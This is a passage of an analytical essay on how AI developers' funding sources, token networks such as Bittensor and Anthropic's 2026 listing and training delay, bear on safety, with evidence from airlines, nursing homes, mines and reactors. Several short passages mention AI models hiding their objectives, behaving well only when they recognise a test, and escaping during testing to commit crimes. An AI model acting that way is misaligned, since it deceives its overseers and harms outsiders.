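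According to the same email, Altman was now working on investments from four or five large companies instead of the ICO, with returns capped at 50 times the money they put in. The companies seemed willing "just for access reasons". OpenAI thus gave up on anonymous buyers with little power and moved towards strategic investors who wanted its technology.

### AI networks that pay in tokens

Among AI developers that have sold tokens, SingularityNET comes closest to being safety-focused. Its founder, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, wants to build AGI that benefits everyone and that no single company controls. SingularityNET's token sale in December 2017 raised about $36 million in roughly a minute. The token's price peaked within weeks, then fell by more than 90% before the end of 2018, along with much of the crypto market. SingularityNET survived, and in 2024 it began merging its token with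 those of two other AI projects. It has not built a model that competes with the leading ones, but $36 million would hardly have been enough for that, whatever its source.

Bittensor issues new tokens continuously to pay for AI work. Fortune (2025) reports that Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019 and that its tokens, called TAO, were worth $2.7 billion in December 2025. The network consists of "subnets", each a small market for one kind of AI task. "Miners" do the task and "validators" score their work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined a version in which miners and validators each got 41% of the new tokens and the subnet's creator got 18%. In that version, participants could also "stake" TAO, or commit tokens to the network, which gave validators more weight in the scoring.

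Such a network could pay for safety research if its validators scored that research highly. But Lui and Sun found that participants' pay was more closely related to their wealth than to their performance. Miners' rewards had a correlation of about 0.5–0.8 with the tokens they had staked and only 0.1–0.3 with their performance scores. In the typical subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake.

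Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have an interest in finding faults. Their data also end in February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Wallets don't correspond exactly to people, since an owner can have many wallets or share one with many others. Still, the findings make it doubtful that a token network rewards good work just because its designers intended it to.

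In April 2026 Covenant AI, which ran three of Bittensor's best-performing subnets, left the network and accused Steeves of keeping control of it despite claims that it had no ruler. TAO fell 15% before partly recovering, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Steeves denied the accusation but apologised to token holders for their losses. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* asked whether Covenant's founder had blown the whistle or carried out a $10 million "rug pull", in which insiders sell their tokens and abandon a project. The episode shows how a dispute over who runs a developer can immediately cause losses for everyone who owns its token.

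Nous Research, which makes open AI models, shows that a developer can have close ties to the crypto industry without depending on token buyers. It designed a system called Psyche to train models on machines around the world, coordinated by a blockchain. In April 2025 it raised $50 million, almost all from the crypto investment firm Paradigm, at a "token valuation" of $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). It was still deciding whether to issue a token (ChainCatcher, *Decentralized AI startup Nous Research completes $50 million Series A funding*). Its next $90 million came from Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft's venture arm and several venture firms, to build a business version of its AI agent (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). Nous's stated cause is opposing centralised AI rather than safety, but if a developer with crypto backers turns to chip makers and venture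 funds as it grows, a safety-focused one would probably do the same.

### VitaDAO and slow research

VitaDAO uses tokens to pay for biomedical research. Since 2021 its token holders have voted on which studies of ageing to fund, and the organisation can take a share of the rights to any resulting discoveries. In 2023 it raised $4.1 million from investors including the venture arm of the drug company Pfizer. This is a small sum. No study has compared VitaDAO's choices with those of an ordinary foundation.

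People will buy tokens to fund research that may take decades to pay off. The organisation that sells the tokens keeps the money even if buyers later sell, so it can wait for results. But holders who plan to sell next month can also vote, and they may prefer a project that makes for an exciting announcement. In medicine this can do only limited damage, because a drug has to pass clinical trials before it goes on sale. Most AI models face no comparable legal test before release, so impatient voters could do more harm at an AI developer.

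### Wide ownership and the problem of withdrawal

The best argument for tokens is that they let many more people own AI and check how its developers behave. Howell and colleagues point out that ICOs can open risky ventures to a broader range of investors and help founders who don't know any venture capitalists. A public blockchain also makes payments unusually easy to inspect. Lui and Sun analysed more than six million records of who had staked what in Bittensor and how much the network had paid them. Nobody outside OpenAI could similarly check the computing power it promised its Superalignment team. A developer could put its safety budget on a public blockchain so that anyone could check that it had spent the money, but this wouldn't show whether the research was good.

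Wide ownership of tokens is hard to achieve. In over half of Bittensor's subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets, so concentration may fall over time.

A dispersed network is also hard to shut down. In June 2026, a US export-control order took two of the most capable AI models offline worldwide in a single evening. *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026) treats this as an argument for decentralised AI. This resilience would be valuable to a developer in a dispute with a government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon.

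The same resilience would be dangerous if a model turned out to help people make weapons, or to resist control. After Covenant left Bittensor, other miners began reviving its three subnets from open-source code, according to MEXC, a crypto exchange. Token holders could see this as a rescue, but reviving a dangerous model would defeat the developer's attempt to withdraw it. Any developer that lets people download a model has this problem, but a token network adds to it by paying whoever keeps the model running.

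Someone may be able to stop those payments. Covenant accused Steeves of suspending its subnets' supply of new tokens. If that is true, he could cut off funding for a dangerous model, but Bittensor's token holders have less control than its supporters believe. If it is false, holders of a majority of the stake might have to agree before the funding stopped, and the model would keep running in the meantime. Even after the funding stopped, anyone with a copy of the model and enough machines could keep running it.

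## Public shareholders

Like tokens, shares in a listed company trade every working day, but their owners also have a legal claim on profits and a right to regular information. In November 2026, Anthropic became the first large safety-focused developer to list, through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own IPO in June but has since delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

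### What a listing adds

Investors in a private developer learn what their shares are worth when it raises money, perhaps once a year, while the share price of a listed developer updates every few seconds. In the United States, a listed developer must also publish its results every quarter, and analysts at banks and research firms forecast them. The share price often drops if profits fall even slightly short of the forecast.

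Suppose a developer has 10 billion shares, and analysts expect a quarterly profit of 50 cents a share. With a month left in the quarter, the company is on track for 49 cents, a shortfall of $100 million. Managers could close the gap by postponing an outside safety evaluation and selling customers the computing time that safety researchers were going to use. Outsiders would see that the company had met the analysts' forecast but probably wouldn't know how it had done so.

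Disclosure law works partly in the other direction. A US company can often keep quiet about bad news until its next report, but it mustn't mislead investors about anything that matters to the value of its shares. If a listed developer promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and secretly supplied a tenth of that amount, investors who lost money when this became public could sue. OpenAI, which wasn't listed, faced no such risk over its 2023 promise to the Superalignment team. But these lawsuits compensate investors for their losses, so they don't address broken promises that have no effect on the share price. The risk of being sued also gives company lawyers a good reason to remove numbers from safety promises.

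Many developers pay their staff partly in shares, and a listing makes those shares easy to sell. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, and that those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. A 10% fall in the price would cost the staff about $23 billion. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that such large stakes could influence how employees approach safety and risk. But a researcher who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign in protest.

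### What a listing removes

A private developer that loses money has to persuade someone to fund it again every year or two. A public listing can end that dependence. When a public shareholder sells, the money comes from another investor, not the company. A pension fund that bought Anthropic's shares in November therefore can't cut off the company's funding the way a venture fund can by refusing to pay the next instalment.

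Public shareholders also have little control over Anthropic, because its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the board. The shareholders have a large claim on its profits, but they have almost no power to remove its managers and no further payments to withhold. Their influence therefore comes mainly from that claim and from the managers' own concern about the share price.

A low share price can still hurt a developer that has plenty of cash. If it pays its staff $10 billion a year in shares, it needs 100 million shares at $100 each but 200 million at $50, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. It would also raise less money from any later share sale, and Anthropic may well need such a sale to meet its compute commitments.

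### Anthropic's offering and its prospectus

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion, not counting the private sale to suppliers. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before fees, and selling shareholders received the rest. Early reports gave the total as $81.3 billion because the banks running the sale had not yet taken up their option on 147 million of the shares. At the third quarter's rate of spending, $91.6 billion would cover Anthropic's operating expenses for about fifteen months without any revenue.

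*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages list risks. In those pages, Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI accident.

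Anthropic is much less specific about how much profit it would give up to prevent such an accident. Its status as a public benefit corporation doesn't settle the amount, and experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in judging whether it is benefiting society. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an admission that Anthropic doesn't fully maximise profits, and as a warning to investors that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Safety researchers have asked Anthropic to be especially careful about this use of AI, so by the company's own account some kinds of caution could be very expensive.

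### Whether shareholders will tolerate caution

Tangermann (2026) argues in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that a listed Anthropic will serve its shareholders "first and foremost", which is too strong as a description of the law. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors would have more room to refuse such an offer.

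Tallarita argues that, regardless of the law, if Anthropic makes a safety decision that is bad for business, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target. Nobody can know that yet, because Anthropic hasn't completed a full quarter as a listed company.

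Amodei answered the critics on the day of the listing, saying Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not yield to business or political pressure. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing.

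Shareholders should arguably want some caution too. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could lower its risk of a company-destroying accident by one percentage point if it delayed a model. The delay would save shareholders $10 billion on average, so they should support it even if it cost them $2 billion in profits.

Shareholders, like venture funds, can't lose more than the value of their shares, so they have a financial reason to oppose a delay that costs them more than it saves them, however much harm it would spare everyone else. A pension fund with holdings across the economy would bear some of that harm, so it has more reason to support the delay, though it may not recognize this or act on it.

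Some investors may have expected costly safety decisions before they bought shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that public benefit status could make some investors discount the shares. People who paid a lower price because they expected such decisions have less reason to complain when the company makes one, and people who dislike them can buy shares in another company. A safety-focused developer's shareholders may therefore be more patient than most. This would be a selection effect and would not show that listing makes investors patient.

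### The training delay of 30 November 2026

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and make the model harder to steal. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

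Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people who build its models (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The second group is only about 2% of its employees, but senior model builders are hard to replace. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable.

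In October, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic has since taken at least some steps alone, though Amodei still wants Congress to impose rules on everyone.

#### How large the delay was

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can benefit from what the researchers learn.

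The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things, because a company can lose six weeks of a narrow commercial lead while the world gains only a few days. But if the delay barely slows Anthropic's research, it may cost shareholders little, in which case their reaction to it doesn't show how they would respond to a delay that cost them more.

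#### What the shares did

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. This added about $190 billion to the company's value, and trading volume was 2.3 times that of the previous trading day (정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). Other AI companies' shares also rose, though mostly by much less.

| Share or index | Change on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.9% |
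| Alphabet | +7.4% |
| Micron | +6.7% |
| Broadcom | +3.8% |
| Nvidia | +1.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% |
| S&P 500 | +0.6% |

AI shares were recovering from a very bad month. The S&P 500 had at one point fallen more than 11% below its record high, mainly because of worries about AI profits, interest rates and tougher regulation, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Alphabet had its own good news, since the investment bank Jefferies had ranked the company's latest Gemini model among the best (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*, 2026).

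Anthropic's shares had begun to recover before the announcement, gaining 11% on the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Monday's figures imply a price of about $82.80 before Friday's gain, just below the offer price, so some of Monday's buyers may simply have thought the shares cheap. Two days later the shares rose another 5.7% within an hour of the market's opening, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026), so large movements were common for this share.

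There was also a rumour that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that some experts thought the claims overblown and that the company hadn't confirmed them. Shares in cybersecurity companies jumped that day, which suggests investors were paying attention to the story. Those who believed it may have bought Anthropic shares because its models looked more powerful than they had thought.

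The timing doesn't settle the matter. Nolan puts the rise at about 7% when the market opened, after Amodei's essay appeared. It reached 11% late in the session, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026), and the rest came by the close. More than half of the gain came hours after investors could have read about the delay. They may have needed time to digest a long essay, or something else may have been raising the price.

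#### What one movement can show

Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by estimating from several months of trading how a share moves with the market, then subtracting the movement expected that day from the actual one. Anthropic had traded for only six days, too few for such an estimate. If its shares normally move as much as the Nasdaq, the unexplained rise is about 14 percentage points, but if they move five times as much, it is less than 9. Neither figure separates the effect of the delay from that of the encryption rumour or bargain hunting.

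The rise in the shares that day is evidence against the claim that public shareholders always punish a safety delay immediately. It doesn't show that they rewarded this delay, because the shares might have risen further without it. It also doesn't show how they would react to a delay that lost Anthropic a quarter's growth, or to a third delay after two that had brought no visible benefit.

Even a 16% fall in the share price would have taken no cash out of the company. A startup that had to close a funding round in January would have risked much more by making the same announcement. This is probably the best evidence so far that a listing can make caution easier. The evidence comes from how the funding works, so it would be just as strong if the shares had fallen.

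If investors do like safety announcements, managers would have a reason to prefer measures that sound impressive and cost little, because investors can see announcements more easily than safety itself. Critics already distrust Anthropic's public image. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, and a few days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

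### Innovation after a listing

Research on companies in other industries covers far more cases. Shai Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared US companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw, so Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to separate the effect of going public from existing differences between the groups. A falling market makes companies withdraw for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their research.

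Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but other inventors cited the new patents roughly 40% less. Many skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less important work. The companies partly made up for these losses by hiring new inventors and buying technology. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders, which suggests that pressure on managers caused part of the decline.

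Anthropic's founders are even better protected from shareholders than those chief executives, so the pressure on them may be weaker. The departure of inventors is more worrying. A safety team may depend on a few people with rare skills, who can now sell their shares and leave, and a developer can't easily replace their knowledge of its models. However, Bernstein measured patents, and much safety research never leads to one.

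### Injuries and analysts' forecasts

The most direct evidence on quarterly earnings pressure concerns physical safety. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched US workplace injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. They compared companies that met or narrowly beat a forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, because a company that only just reaches its forecast is more likely to have strained to do so.

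Caskey and Ozel found that about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of about 12%. They linked this to heavier workloads and to cuts in spending that managers could easily postpone, probably including some spending on safety. The difference was smaller where unions were stronger and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more.

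The study can't prove that forecasts caused the injuries, because an unexpectedly busy quarter could both tire workers and bring profits up to the forecast. But the pattern fits the example of the missing cent, and AI developers have fewer of the protections that helped. Few of their employees belong to unions, and Anthropic warns that insurers may be unable to cover the worst accidents. A workplace injury also appears in official records within months, while a rushed evaluation of a model might never become known.

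### Pollution by listed and private companies

Pollution, like an AI accident, mostly harms people who own no part of the company. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, 2020) compared greenhouse gas emissions from US companies in the same industries, allowing for size, location and other differences. Independent private companies emitted less than listed ones and were less likely to receive penalties from the environmental regulator.

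Private companies owned by investment funds polluted about as much as listed ones. Among listed companies, those with larger boards and more shares held by mutual funds emitted less. These are correlations, and owners who care about their neighbours may be the ones who choose to stay independent. But if the pattern reflects what owners demand, the important change comes when a company takes money from professional investors, whether or not it is listed. Anthropic did that years before its listing, so the danger that critics date from November 2026 may have begun earlier.

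## Financial pressure and safety in other industries

A company that runs short of money may cut back on safety, no matter who owns it. Economists have tested this in aviation, manufacturing, health care, mining and nuclear power, where officials count crashes, injuries and deaths. They have usually found more harm at companies with more debt or lower profits, but some workplaces became safer under owners who cared mainly about profit.

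### Airlines with low profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) in the previous year. It used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures.

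The relationship between airlines' profits and accidents was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. Lasting differences between airlines, such as having managers who are better at both making money and avoiding accidents, therefore can't explain it.

Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2–3% fewer accidents among the smaller airlines in the sample, but profits had no clear effect among the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, may have watched them more closely. The average airline had a fatal accident only about once in six years, so the data were too sparse to rule out that profits had the same effect on airlines of every size.

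Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazards, such as near-collisions, that do no serious damage. Airlines reported almost 30 times as many incidents as accidents. For small airlines, an extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, but the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. A careful airline may report more of its near misses than a careless one, so a high count doesn't always mean that an airline is less safe.

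A later study by Madsen suggests that the poorest airlines aren't necessarily the most dangerous. It covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to BYU, found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. Each 10% deviation from the target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Like the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study that narrowly met analysts' forecasts, an airline just short of its target has the most to gain from a small cut in maintenance.

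### Debt, injuries and recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with their owners' finances from 2002 to 2009. These workplaces had about four injuries a year per hundred workers. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. Debt in later years didn't predict injuries in earlier ones, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

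Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They then turned to three events that changed companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- a 2004 tax holiday for US companies that brought foreign profits home;
- the credit crisis of 2007–2008, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due;
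- swings in the oil price, which changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

The estimates imply that a large but ordinary rise in cash flow (one standard deviation) would lower a company's injury rate by about 8–12%. Some unmeasured difference between companies could explain any one of these results, but to explain all three it would have to produce the same pattern each time. The oil test, however, covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. An older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study's sample was small and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

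Safety is tempting to cut because it costs money now and its benefits are slow and hard to prove. Companies seldom track what they spend on it, so Cohn and Wardlaw knew as little about safety budgets as outsiders know about an AI developer's, but they could count injuries instead.

Lenders can add to the pressure through control rights. When a borrower breaks a condition of its loan, the lender can often demand changes in how the company operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after such breaches, and attributed this to cost-cutting that lenders imposed.

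Debt seems to affect the safety of customers as well as workers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt recalled products more often, and for more serious faults. Companies with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls, which makes it more plausible that debt caused them.

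A recall depends on a company's decision to act as well as on the fault. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, Xie (2018) found that vehicle makers delayed large safety recalls until they had refinanced debt that was about to fall due. An AI developer that found a serious flaw a month before closing a funding round would have the same motive to wait.

The effect of debt on safety may also depend on what happens to a company that doesn't pay. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China and the United States, found that companies with more debt had more product failures where lenders could enforce their claims, but fewer where enforcement was weak. By that reasoning, Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, which it can hardly leave, should put more pressure on safety than the SpaceXAI contract, which it can soon cancel.

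### When owners seeking profit take over

A private equity fund buys whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell them at a profit within several years. The fund therefore has a large claim on each company's returns, full control of the company and a deadline for selling it.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied US nursing homes bought by private equity funds. The homes admitted healthier patients under their new owners, so simple death rates would have been misleading. After adjusting for how patients were matched to homes, the study found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase, or 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

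The homes employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards. Some of the money may have gone to interest and rent. PESP, a group that campaigns on private equity, cites figures from the 2021 draft in which interest payments rose by about 325% and lease payments by 75%, while cash on hand fell by about 38%. Patients became 50% more likely to take antipsychotic drugs, possibly because there were fewer nurses.

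Most US nursing homes already had profit-seeking owners, and Penn LDI notes that the researchers could compare private equity with these other owners. An ordinary profit motive therefore doesn't explain the deaths. The main doubt is whether the 11% estimate applies to everyone in the homes, because Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling on a subset of patients.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues, 2021) found a large, lasting fall in injury rates after private equity funds bought companies listed on the US stock market. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11–15%. Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier results would have suggested more injuries, since buyouts usually add debt.

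The new owners seem to have profited from the improvement. Companies where injuries fell most were more likely to return to the stock market later, which is one way a fund gets its money back. Blumberg, in *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*, quotes a former private equity executive as saying that safe workplaces improve morale and keep staff from leaving. A 2018 draft by Cohn and colleagues found no fall in injuries at companies that were already private, and linked the fall at listed companies to relief from short-term market pressure. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that coal mines became more dangerous under listed owners.

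Funds choose which companies to buy, and they may have picked ones whose safety was easy to improve. A company can also lower its injury rate by moving dangerous jobs to contractors, but most of the job cuts after these buyouts were at workplaces with few injuries.

From the late 1990s, regulated US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the safety records of these reactors before and after the sales with those of reactors that stayed with their utilities. Safety at the sold reactors didn't get worse, and on some measures it improved.

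An owner in a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever a fault shuts down its reactor. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown costs nearly $1 million in sales, so maintenance that prevents faults can easily pay for itself. The study measured events such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation, but not meltdowns. An owner could become better at preventing routine faults without becoming better at preventing a disaster.

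### When the manufacturer pays for the study

A funder can also affect safety by paying for the research that is supposed to measure it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

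The evidence on harms was much weaker. Manufacturers' studies appeared 37% more likely to report favourable results on harms, but the uncertainty ranged from 36% less likely to nearly three times as likely. Companies may also choose to test products they have good reason to think will work. But the usual checks on a study's quality didn't explain the difference, so a manufacturer's study could pass them and still have been influenced by its sponsor.

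AI developers run many of their own safety tests and pay for some of the others. Like a drug company, a developer can get a favorable result without falsifying data, by choosing which dangers to test for or which rival model to compare with its own. But drug companies must also satisfy a regulator that can demand more trials.

### Why the results differ

Four conditions help explain why the same pressure did harm in some places and not in others: whether outsiders can see the harm, whether it costs the owner money, whether safety and output rise together, and whether a regulator inspects.

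The clearest evidence on how the incentive to produce more affects safety comes from metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, US mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. Stopping work to fix a hazard costs more when each tonne of metal is worth more. But injuries fell when the mines received extra cash without a greater incentive to produce.

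| Setting | Can outsiders see the harm? | Does it cost the owner? | Do safety and output rise together? | Does a regulator inspect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines with low profits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, perhaps less closely at small airlines | More accidents, mainly at small airlines |
| Workplaces of indebted companies | Mostly | Slowly | Over years, but not at once | Occasionally | More injuries |
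| Listed companies after buyouts | Mostly | Yes, when the fund sells | Over several years | Occasionally | Fewer injuries |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Poorly | Little | No, because nurses cost money | Yes | More deaths |
| Reactors after sale | Through official reports | Yes | Yes | Constantly | No worse, and better on some measures |
| Mines when prices rise | Mostly | Less than stopping work | No | Yes | More injuries |

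The nursing homes and the reactors differ most. When a nursing home patient dies, the family can seldom tell whether one more nurse would have prevented the death, and the owner saves that nurse's wages every week. A reactor's owner, by contrast, earns nothing from a plant that has shut down.

These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and none of the studies set out to test all four conditions. With four conditions and six settings, one could explain almost any set of results. The effect of output has the best support, because Charles and colleagues could separate it from the effect of cash.

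### The four conditions in AI

#### Whether outsiders can see the harm

Customers soon notice if a coding tool deletes their files, but not if a model behaves well in a test only because it recognises the test. A developer under financial pressure therefore has more reason to fix the coding tool than to look for hidden goals in its models.

Safety is also harder to judge in AI than in a nursing home. The owner of a nursing home knows how many nurses are on duty and roughly what they do for patients. An AI developer may not know whether its safety methods work, so even a well-funded developer could spend generously on safety and still release a dangerous model.

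#### Whether harm costs the owner money

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt other people. If an AI coding agent puts a bug into a customer's main system, the customer can sue or leave. If a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, the victims may never have dealt with the developer, which loses money only if a court makes it pay.

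Even if developers were liable for the accidents they cause, a small startup would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a $10 billion accident, while Anthropic could in principle cover all of it. Liability would therefore give a large developer better incentives than a small one, unless the possible damage exceeds what the large developer is worth. Expecting a government to step in after a catastrophe could also weaken those incentives.

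How careful a company is also depends on what it fears could bankrupt it. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which companies that mainly fear running out of profit take too little care, while those that mainly fear a ruinous accident may take more care than is worthwhile. A startup with three months of cash left is in the first group. A developer with years of cash and a great deal to lose is closer to the second, though competition could still push it to rush.

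Trout proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, so that developers would pay for their risks in advance through premiums. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but discusses the weaknesses of insurance at length. The proposal would need insurers able to cover the loss, and Anthropic's prospectus gives reason to doubt that they exist.

#### Whether safety and output rise together

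Some safety work makes a model more useful, and businesses will pay more for a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their secrets. A profit-seeking funder may help this kind of work as much as the reactors' new owners helped reactor safety.

Other safety work, such as delaying a model or giving scarce chips to safety researchers, reduces output. The mines are the better comparison for this work, and they suggest that a rich developer still faces financial pressure. If Anthropic resembled a mine, its booming sales would make it less safe, even though its cash would help.

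Financial pressure could therefore change the mix of safety work without reducing the total. A developer might hire more people to make its models reliable but spend less time on dangers that no customer has encountered. Its safety budget might even rise, though outsiders may not be able to see it.

#### Whether a regulator inspects

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and can order a reactor to shut down. No regulator supervises AI developers as closely. Profit-seeking owners did little damage in nuclear power, where they had to meet the same standards as the previous owners, but with less supervision they may do more in AI.

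Inspection alone may not be enough to protect safety from financial pressure. US nursing homes are inspected, yet private equity ownership still raised mortality. Inspectors can more easily check how many nurses a home employs than whether those nurses reach patients in time. The problem would be worse for AI inspectors, because a developer could complete every required test without anyone knowing whether the tests would detect a deceptive model.

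### Where the comparison is weakest

All these studies count harms that happen often. Rose had data on about 980 accidents over 726 airline-years and still couldn't say for certain whether profits mattered more at small airlines than at large ones. Researchers studying AI developers can't draw on anything near that number of catastrophes.

Suppose five developers operate for ten years. Each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year if it is careful, and a 2% chance if funders push it to be careless. The chance that all five get through the decade without a catastrophe is about 60% if they are careful and about 36% if they are careless. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the developers had been careful, even though carelessness doubles each developer's annual risk.

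The financial incentives that made some owners careful are also weaker when harm is rare. A reactor's owner loses money from routine faults every year and can learn which repairs are worth their cost. A fund that plans to sell a developer in five years will probably have sold it before any catastrophe that its cuts made more likely. In the example, even a careless developer has about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for those five years, in which case the fund would keep its profit.

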